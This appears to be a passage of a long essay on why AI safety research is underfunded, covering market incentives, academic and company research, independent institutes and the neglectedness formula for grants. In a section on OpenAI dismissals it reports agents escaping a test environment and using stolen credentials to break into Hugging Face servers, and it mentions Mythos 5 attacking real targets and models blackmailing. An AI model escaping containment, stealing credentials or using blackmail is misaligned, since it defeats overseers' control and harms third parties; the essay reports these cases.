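A company that considers only its own gain will fund the first project and stop, because the second would cost it $10 million and bring it only $6 million. If the five companies decided together, they would fund three projects, and if they also counted the benefit to the public, they would fund all four. They might not fund even the first, since each company gets its $12 million even if a rival pays, and all five may wait for another to fund it.

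If the argument is right, companies will fund too little research, though not necessarily none, and the size of the shortfall depends on the industry. A company that received half of the five companies' joint benefit would gain $30 million from the first project and $15 million from the second, so it would fund both. A company can also keep a result secret to gain an advantage, which makes the research more attractive to it but leaves its rivals' systems no safer.

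Some safety research also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies have refined this method extensively. Trout expects them to do too little exploratory research, such as work on entirely new kinds of AI that would be safe by design, because they must pay for it before they see any return and rivals can copy the ideas. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance, but the point about exploratory research is standard economics. It applies to the questions in this report because working out what goals a far more capable system would have is exploratory, unlike refining a chatbot so that it refuses dangerous requests more reliably.

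Most of the support for this argument is theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, for example, much of the harm falls on the victims rather than on the company.

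*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer for itself, or the provider can pay for training that makes them rarer for every agency.

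In Tsoy's model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because it recovers only part of its customers' gain through fees. If a project costs the provider $10 million and saves customers $15 million, but the provider can charge only $7.5 million more, it loses money. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who aren't the provider's customers, so its fees would reflect even less of the benefit of preventing one.

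Companies sometimes solve this problem by pooling their efforts. Trout describes how American nuclear operators realised after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and spreads good practice. The institute worked partly because a government regulator could revoke licences. AI companies have a Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is very far from doing anything similar.

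### What universities reward

For a long time, few academics took up the questions about AI that companies neglect, even though governments fund basic science in every field, much of it at universities, because markets supply too little of it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe".

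The need to publish also steers academics away from some questions. In the forum discussion *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one commenter says that serious AI conferences and journals expect a paper to either show that something works or explain a known phenomenon with theory. A paper about the goals of a system that nobody has built does neither. The commenter could not imagine how a student would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous agent to fill a dissertation. Turner's 2022 thesis on power-seeking suggests that it can be done, but Turner turned the question into theorems about a standard model, which computer scientists know how to judge. Questions that nobody has made this precise are harder to publish.

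Questions about AI goals also don't fit neatly within one department. Philosophers such as Tarsney and Thorstad can write about instrumental convergence, but few philosophers have the skills to test such ideas on real models, and a computer scientist may get little credit for a philosophical argument. Divisions between fields can waste effort too. Researchers in language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they do not take part in mainstream academic conferences.

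Peer review is slow for a field in which companies release new models every few weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewing is unpaid, and enough overworked academics have used ChatGPT to do it that one large machine-learning conference publicly condemned the practice. Delay harms tests of the latest model much more than it harms theory, because a new release doesn't affect whether Turner's theorems are true. Slow publication therefore cannot explain why so few academics work on the theory of goals.

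Academics also lack the computing power to train leading models. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000, along with hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. Academics can still put questions to commercial models, as in the studies of model preferences, and experiment on smaller models that companies have released, but they cannot train a leading model in two different ways and compare the results. Many researchers conclude that they have to join a company, although Transformer found that some company employees have little more access than academics do.

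Higher pay also draws researchers from universities to companies. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Tomek Korbak, for example, did a PhD on aligning language models and then worked on the subject at Anthropic and OpenAI. People also move back to universities, so the pay gap alone does not show how much expertise universities lose.

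Even so, universities produce a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 795 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 383 from five large AI companies. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences has risen since then, and students are keen on the subject. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

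Academic reluctance therefore explains the neglect in 2015 better than the gaps in 2026. The new academic research has mostly gone into subjects that suit conferences, and the number of papers on agent foundations has hardly changed. One commenter in the forum discussion predicted something like this, but guessed that 0.05% of academic safety research might still be critical to the hardest alignment problems. If 1,282 safety papers appeared every year, the number Silva counted for 2025, that would be about two papers every three years. The guess illustrates how a large field could neglect a question and still contribute something important to it.

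### What companies choose to study

The companies have the models, the chips and a record of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues compared the research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of the six universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which includes language models, and used a language model to help pick out the 1,178 on safety and reliability. The table divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper.

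| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Share on high-risk uses and harms | 6% | 4% |

The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, and other researchers cited the companies' papers far more often. Their safety research concentrated on alignment and model testing, mostly before release. They studied bias less and less, leaving it largely to academics. They also published little on what happens once people use a product. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers and 16 academic ones on persuasion, flattery, addictive features and the gaming of reward signals.

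They blame commercial incentives, because alignment makes a product better, while evidence that a product manipulates its users could bring lawsuits. More surprisingly, they also blame the influence of people who worry about existential risk. They think this concern has led companies to look for danger inside the model and neglect how people use it. One of their examples of misplaced attention is research on models' values, which is close to what Alexander thought hardly anyone studied.

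That is good evidence that a commercial motive can support research on the goals of AI systems, at least today's. It is weaker evidence for research on far more capable systems, because a company can sell its current model without knowing what goals those systems would have.

Strauss and colleagues found the papers on high-risk uses by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which will miss some. Their citation data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, so they understate the companies' influence. More importantly, they could count only what companies published. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A company may therefore know the answer to a question on which it has published nothing.

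In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and examined the companies' incentives to pursue each approach. They identified three gaps: safety by design, risks from interactions between AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Trout's argument explains the first gap well, since safety by design calls for exploratory research.

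Companies can also discourage research by controlling what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. According to the employee, most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and staff learned to avoid projects they expected reviewers to block. This is one anonymous person's account, and companies do publish embarrassing findings, such as Anthropic's research on blackmail by its own models. A company may gain customers or goodwill by being frank, but it still decides which findings to publish.

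### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for company researchers to work with outsiders. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

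OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

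In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with them. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve "monitorability", which is people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and notice when something is wrong. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

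The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found, and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling what they share, and a company that could not protect its secrets might stop inviting evaluators. But Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. If remaining staff cannot tell why the three lost their jobs, some may avoid outside evaluators altogether, even if OpenAI never intended that.

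Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have already become afraid to speak. They may be right, but they have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. They also credit OpenAI for working with outside auditors over the summer and for a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The dispute shows that this research depends on permission, which a company can narrow or withdraw, but it does not show that companies refuse to let outsiders study their models.

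### Specialists outside universities and companies

Donors can pay for research because it benefits the public, so in principle they can fund all four projects in the example above. A specialist at an independent institute also does not have to publish a steady run of conference papers or get approval from a communications team. It is harder to tell whether this freedom produces better research.

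The forum debate *The role of academia in AI Safety* presents both sides. Some commenters argue that when a field has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, progress comes from individuals or small, close groups who spend years on the core problem. Academics, they say, must choose problems they can finish quickly with today's systems. One commenter points to mechanistic interpretability, where much of the progress came from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that full-time attention helps, but not that independent institutes are needed, since Olah worked at companies.

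The original poster replies that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. The poster thinks the need to publish forces people to turn vague worries into concrete problems and solutions, and that the lack of concrete problems may be keeping excellent researchers out of the field. Another commenter suggests that the AI safety community define the problems and academics solve them. Turner's theorems partly fit this pattern, since they made an older, informal idea precise. But someone still has to do the early, imprecise thinking, which universities reward least.

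Funding specialists for their accumulated skill is easier to defend. When OpenAI needed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR already had staff experienced in testing advanced models. An academic department would have struggled to assemble such a team in a few weeks, and a rival company would have had a conflict of interest.

Independence is a matter of degree. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. AI safety researchers often have friends, colleagues or partners at the companies or institutes they assess. Most of the people Transformer spoke to thought that researchers handled these conflicts in good faith. But an institute that takes no money from AI companies may still rely on a single donor, and Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of what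 the field's main donors expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which made these criticisms.

Such a small community can work fast. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing acquaintances can also keep good outsiders away and let a few ideas dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Summerfield and colleagues raised a similar worry about research on scheming, most of which came from overlapping authors in one close-knit community. Researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into an ambiguous result, and colleagues who share that expectation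 are less likely to object.

Many specialists also avoid the venues where their work would usually be criticized. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Researchers who post on forums such as LessWrong get quick, detailed comments, but mostly from readers who share their assumptions. Outside reviewers may be slow and badly informed, but they can still notice assumptions that everyone in the field takes for granted.

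A small study suggests that research in the field gets little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger project. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be from zero to 27.8%, at 95% confidence. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the result would support a set of research standards that Navaie proposes. The full study will use at least 30 papers and two coders.

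The test was also hard to pass, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result. Other researchers usually cannot repeat the work until they have seen it. A fairer test would count how many results somebody else had checked two years later. Navaie also chose papers by topic, regardless of whether they came from universities, companies or independent institutes, so the result is a reason to worry about standards in alignment research generally. It does not show that independent specialists are worse than anyone else. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining uncertainty.

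Outsiders check some of the most important events. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI reran the situations in which Mythos 5 had attacked real targets. Ordinary research findings get less scrutiny. Navaie argues that the usual incentives, which favour novelty and rapid publication, poorly suit a field concerned with rare disasters. Specialists who don't need to publish quickly could sometimes repeat one another's experiments, but only if their funders value that as much as new results.

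## How neglect changes the value of a grant

A donor who wants to support research that companies and universities leave undone still has to judge how much good one more grant would do. That depends partly on what others have already funded, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. For example, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University said in a 2016 talk that writing the first book on superintelligence is a big deal compared with writing the 101st. Donors who compare causes often use a three-factor formula to estimate how much earlier funding changes the value of a new grant.

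### The three-factor formula

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Coefficient Giving with creating the approach, and defines each factor as a ratio so that a donor can multiply them:

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

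neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wants to know.

Suppose a field spends $50 million a year. Solving 1% of its problem would be worth $20 million to society, and a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of the problem. A grant of $1 million increases resources by 2%, which solves 0.2% of the problem and is worth $4 million. Each dollar does $4 of good. (These values are invented.)

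Cotton-Barratt's version uses calculus. If V is the value created, S the share of the problem solved and W the total work done, then

dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (dS / (dW/W)) × (1/W)

The last term is one divided by the work already done. He prefers to call it "uncrowdedness" because some people say "neglected" when they mean that a problem deserves more resources. A crowded problem can still deserve more resources. He thinks climate change may deserve more of the world's money than almost anything else, but an extra dollar may do more good elsewhere because so many people already work on climate change.

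Because the terms cancel, the formula is true of every problem and does not prove that money does less good in a larger field. If tractability doubled whenever a field doubled in size, the next dollar would always be worth the same. Neglectedness matters as much as its advocates think only if tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that accepts much of the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

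### Logarithmic returns

Constant tractability means that each 1% increase in resources solves the same amount of the problem, however large the field is. Total progress is then k ln(x), where x is spending, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that is higher for easier problems. The next dollar adds k/x, the slope of this curve. Each doubling produces the same progress, so going from $50 million to $100 million achieves as much as going from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion.

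Those starting points roughly match funding for AI safety in 2020, by Ord's upper estimate, and in 2026, by what the main donors expect to give. The two totals measure slightly different things, so the comparison is only illustrative. An extra $1 million increases a $50 million field by 2% and a $1.8 billion field by less than 0.06%. On this assumption alone, the value of that $1 million falls 36-fold, so the grant that did $4 of good per dollar in the example would now do about 11 cents.

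80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. A 36-fold fall lowers a problem's score by 3.1 points. If nothing else had changed, a problem that led another by six points in 2020 would now lead by 2.9, which is a close call.

One reason to expect a logarithm is that nobody knows how hard a research problem is until somebody solves it. Suppose a team has spent $1 million without success, and the full cost is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Paying for either range gives the same chance of success, but the second costs a hundred times as much. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt showed that under this kind of assumption the next dollar adds k/z to the chance of success, where z is all the money spent so far. If a solution is worth B, the next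 dollar is worth kB/z, which is the three-factor formula again, with B for importance, k for tractability and 1/z for neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the formula, and took the match as some evidence that it is robust. The evidence is modest because the result depends on assuming that the full cost is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude.

Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion essay that total progress across a field's many problems should also be roughly logarithmic. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. At that steady rate, if resources double every 15 years, each doubling yields the same number of discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although researchers have suggested other causes, such as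 changes in regulation.

Health charities are a more direct example. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large donors have since paid for most of that work, and the cheapest programmes still open to individual donors cost around $3,000 per life saved. This is good evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence about whether they follow a logarithm.

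### What could make up for crowding

A donor who accepts the 36-fold fall might still think AI safety is as good a cause as it was in 2020, because the other two factors, importance and tractability, may have risen. A sixfold rise in each would cancel the fall.

Where a problem's importance rests on the probability of a catastrophe, it can rise only until that probability reaches 100%. A donor who thought in 2020 that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and now thinks 6%, should rate the problem six times as important. A donor who already thought 20% can raise that at most fivefold, and even then would need tractability to rise about sevenfold to justify further giving. So the more worried donors were in 2020, the less they can justify further giving by becoming more worried.

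Estimates of how far tractability can vary also differ. When 80,000 Hours redefined the factor in 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggested that doubling the resources for an easy problem might reduce the damage it does by 10% to 100%, but might solve only 1% of a slow one. If a problem moved from the slow group to the easy one, the gain in tractability could offset a large increase in the resources already going to it.

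Cotton-Barratt expects less variation among problems that people might be able to solve. In his model, k = p / ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y. If an even chance of success requires total spending to reach 100 times its current level, k is 0.11. If it requires a million times the current level, k is 0.036. The second problem looks ten thousand times harder, but the next dollar spent on it is still worth a third as much, because k depends on the logarithm of y/z.

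He allows for exceptions. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine at any price, and nobody can send people to another star soon. Research on the goals of advanced AI may have been a bit like interstellar travel when Alexander and his readers argued about Turing's punch cards, because researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on. Now they can retrain one and observe how its dispositions change, as Kutasov and colleagues did. If that moved the subject from "too early" to "hard but possible", its tractability may have risen more than tenfold, and a donor could reasonably think the best grants of 2026 are better than those of 2015. This reasoning applies much less to purely theoretical questions, which philosophers could work on just as well in 2015.

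A crowded field can also be good value in absolute terms. Cotton-Barratt's rough figures for nuclear fusion were $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year from a solution, and an even chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much. These give about $22 of benefit per dollar. On those figures, society should spend more on fusion even though the field already receives $5 billion a year.

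A donor choosing between causes does the most good when the last dollar given to each does equal good, since otherwise moving a dollar would help. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied this principle to its giving on global health and wellbeing. If returns are logarithmic, the principle means spending on each cause in proportion to its importance multiplied by its tractability. 80,000 Hours puts spending against factory farming at under $100 million a year and spending on global health at about $300 billion. AI safety, at $1.8 billion, receives at least 18 times as much as work against factory farming but less than a hundredth as much as global health. Whether $1.8 billion is too little therefore depends on how important and tractable a donor thinks each cause is.

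### Whether the logarithm is right

The 36-fold fall depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Economists often use a family of curves in which the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x^η. The exponent η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish, and η = 1 gives the logarithm.

| Assumption | η | Fall in value when spending grows 36-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 0 | none |
| Model of GiveWell's giving | 0.375 | 3.8-fold |
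| Square-root returns | 0.5 | 6-fold |
| Logarithmic returns | 1 | 36-fold |

The value of 0.375 comes from Open Philanthropy, which used it in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's grants. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking, and suggests that it may have chosen them partly for mathematical convenience. GiveWell's charities mostly scale up methods that already work, such as handing out malaria medicine, so their returns may well diminish more slowly than those of research.

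Some evidence supports a square-root relationship in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. AI safety is a young field, which supports the smaller, sixfold fall. But Cotton-Barratt points out that counting eminent people is a doubtful way to measure progress.

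The value of a grant also depends on whether x is this year's spending or all spending to date. 80,000 Hours explains the difference using malaria. Nets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many people have received one recently. Scientists need to invent a vaccine only once, so the value of more vaccine research depends on everything spent on it so far. If a field spends $100 million a year for ten years and then $1 billion in the eleventh, its annual spending rises tenfold but its cumulative spending only doubles. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar falls by nine tenths if x is annual spending and by half if x is cumulative spending.

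A theorem about power-seeking needs proving only once, but new models need new tests because results for one model may not apply to the next. How crowded theoretical work on goals is therefore depends more on all the work done so far than on one year's funding. After a sudden surge in funding, such as the one in 2026, comparing annual totals probably exaggerates that crowding.

### Very small fields

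The logarithmic model fails when a field has almost no funding, because the first dollar may achieve nothing. Under the model, that dollar would be worth more than any other in the world, since k/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. But suppose a useful experiment needs $3 million of computing, two engineers and someone who knows what to test. The first $1 million produces no result, while the same sum given to a field that already has the rest makes the experiment possible. Returns rise until the field has the minimum it needs, then diminish.

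80,000 Hours thinks very early work on a problem could be unusually valuable because a first attempt reveals whether the problem is easier than people thought. It also thinks increasing returns are possible while fewer than about 100 people work on a problem, though it expects diminishing returns for broad areas. AI safety passed that size long ago, but agent foundations, with eight full-time equivalents, may still be small enough for increasing returns. If so, one small grant to a lone theorist could do less good than the formula implies, and a grant large enough to form a group could do more per dollar.

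The two subjects also receive different amounts of money, which a single total for AI safety doesn't show. In December 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would help the world cope with transformative AI have no significant project working on them. His examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. He attributes this to a shortage of promising applications.

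Suppose that $2 million of the $1.8 billion goes to the theory of AI goals. An extra $1 million would increase spending on that theory by half, a proportional increase 900 times as large as the same grant would produce across the whole field. The grant's value also depends on how important the theory is. If the theory accounts for 1% of the value of solving the whole problem and is equally tractable, the grant is nine times as valuable as one spread across the field. If it accounts for 0.1%, the grant is slightly less valuable.

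80,000 Hours warns that people can make almost any cause look pressing by defining it narrowly. Measuring importance and spending for the same problem guards against this. An advocate who cites the danger of human extinction to show importance, but the budget of a handful of theorists to show neglectedness, is measuring two different problems.

80,000 Hours usually counts only money aimed directly at a problem, and accounts for related research by lowering its estimate of tractability. Biologists, for instance, have tried many ideas relevant to ageing while studying particular diseases, so doubling the small budget for ageing itself would solve less than one might hope. The same adjustment applies to scaling laws. Companies already study these for their own purposes, so a donor who looked only at charitable spending would overestimate the value of another study.

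### From $40 million to over $140 million

Coefficient Giving's experience appears to contradict the assumption of logarithmic returns. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) reported that the funder's technical AI safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025. The team had tripled its staff and thought the impact per dollar of its grants had "stayed about the same". Mendel stressed that this held for the best grants as well as the marginal ones.

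If returns are logarithmic, the value of a new dollar should have fallen, though not necessarily 3.5-fold, because the size of the fall depends on how much the whole field grew. Coefficient Giving's total commitments to AI safety roughly doubled that year. If the whole field's funding did too, a new dollar should have done about half as much good.

The team probably could not have noticed a halving. Mendel was writing in November 2025, when most of that year's grants had barely had time to produce research, so the team was comparing its expectations of new grants with its expectations of old ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers in this field rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. A team that judges grants this way can lower its standards without realising it as its budget grows.

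The uneven results of grants also make the comparison harder. Cotton-Barratt notes that measuring five people gives a decent estimate of average height, but digging in five random places gives a terrible estimate of how much gold there is, because a few places hold most of it. If one grant in a hundred produces most of the benefit, a team that makes a hundred grants in a year has a better than one in three chance of making none of that kind. Its average benefit per grant could halve or double between years by luck.

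Mendel also had a reason to present the work favourably, since the post advertised jobs on the team. Grantmakers have private information, such as details of how projects are going, so their opinion deserves some weight. Outside experts could provide better evidence if, in 2028 for example, they scored a sample of grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

Even if Mendel is right, the team's experience does not show what happens when only money increases, because its staff tripled too. A bakery that triples both its flour and its bakers may sell three times as much bread at the same cost per loaf, but it would waste flour if it tripled only the flour. Returns to money could still diminish steeply for a team of fixed size.

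### When people are scarcer than money

The formula treats resources as one quantity, but research needs several that cannot easily replace each other. 80,000 Hours' scoring table pairs $1 billion of annual spending with 10,000 full-time staff, and at that ratio a field with $1.8 billion would have about 18,000. McAleese estimated 1,100 for AI safety in 2025, and even twice that would be far fewer. Expensive computing explains part of the gap, and some of the 2026 money will pay for later years. Still, the field looks much less crowded when measured by staff than by spending. 80,000 Hours advises using whichever measure makes a problem look more crowded. If skilled people are the scarce input, that rule overstates how crowded the field is for someone deciding whether to work in it.

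Money can attract more researchers, but the cost of each one rises. Suppose 100 researchers earn $200,000 each, and institutes can hire ten more only by offering $250,000. If they then have to pay everyone the same, the wage bill rises from $20 million to $27.5 million. Each new researcher has cost $750,000, three times the advertised salary. Of the extra $7.5 million, $5 million goes to people who were already doing the work, although some of them might otherwise have left for companies. Training new researchers may be cheaper, but it takes time and needs experienced supervisors.

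A shortage of grantmakers can also limit funding. Muehlhauser, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually stay unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, and both want more people to apply. The claim is still plausible, because an organisation with spare money and good proposals would have little reason to withhold grants if it had enough staff to assess them.

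Another grantmaker adds less value than those sums suggest. Money that isn't granted this year can still be granted next year, so a grantmaker who gives away $30 million now can take credit only for the benefit of acting a year sooner, which may be large or small. But sometimes a delay ends a project. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

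Grantmakers also help create the projects they fund. Mendel says Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Theorem later raised money from investors at a high valuation, which shows that investors expect profits but not whether the company has made AI safer.

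A shortage of grantmakers affects some subjects more than others. In the comments on Mendel's post, a colleague says that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else on it knew those areas as well. A critic in the same discussion thinks most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment and so pass over work that specialists would support. If either is right, theoretical work on AI goals can remain underfunded even when the largest donor has more money than it can spend.

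Ways of saving staff time can make this worse. Coefficient Giving has begun to make much bigger grants, including $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. One large grant takes far less work than a hundred small ones, but a subject with eight specialists cannot absorb a large grant. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes another remedy, judging project ideas separately from the people who might carry them out. A theorist could then suggest a project without having to run it, and a good manager could apply without having thought of it. This would make scarce expertise go further, but someone would still have to recognise a good idea about AI goals.

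A small donor who gives to a fund that already has more money than its staff can allocate may therefore add almost nothing this year, however few people work on the subject. The same donor could do much more by finding a theorist whom the large funders have no time to assess, or by paying an expert for a few weeks to assess several. That takes knowledge of the field as well as money, and a donor without that knowledge has to rely on the judgement of someone who has it.

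## Why neglect alone does not justify a priority

A donor who cannot assess research directly can still look at what researchers choose to study. If thousands of capable people have passed over a question, some of them may have had good reasons. In the three-factor formula, neglect counts as a sign that the next dollar will go further. But neglect is usually also evidence against funding the question at all.

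### When experts stay away

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped reading attempts to square the circle with a ruler and compass. Few serious mathematicians worked on the problem after that. A donor who funded it because it was neglected would have wasted the money, because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the construction is impossible. Experts also avoid questions they consider confused and questions that nobody yet has the tools to study.

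Suppose there are 1,000 research questions and 10% of them are valuable. Experts are fairly good at telling which, so they neglect only 30% of the valuable questions but 80% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

| | Neglected | Crowded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not valuable | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Chance of being valuable | 4% | 28% | 10% |

A donor who knows nothing else about two questions should prefer the neglected one only if an extra dollar there would do more than seven times as much good, assuming each question turned out to be valuable. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good in a field with a hundredth of the money, so the expected good from funding the neglected question would still be about 14 times as great. With square-root returns, an extra dollar does only ten times as much good, so the expected good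 would be about 1.4 times as great.

The sevenfold penalty depends on how well experts choose. If they neglected 60% of the valuable questions instead of 30%, the penalty would fall to about 2.4, and if they chose at random there would be no penalty. It also shrinks when the donor has other evidence. For example, a donor who has studied the arguments and thinks a question has an even chance of being valuable should lower that to 27% if experts neglect it, or raise it to 78% if they crowd into it, which makes the penalty less than threefold.

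Some experts think the questions about advanced AI are confused. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction about superintelligence, and call it "a scandal" that this fiction still shapes them. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what both "intelligence" and "generality" mean. If "intelligence" does not refer to a single thing, the question of how fast it will grow may have no answer.

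That is a fair criticism of some research on the structure of intelligence, since even a large common factor in test scores need not reflect one ability. It applies less to research on goals. People can ask whether a model will attack a real server, or how long software efficiency takes to double, without using the word "intelligence".

The best reply to the whole objection is to find out why experts stay away. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, did this over several years. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but that he did not consider the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) a strong opportunity for donors. He explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's ideas, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments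 they were not bothering to state.

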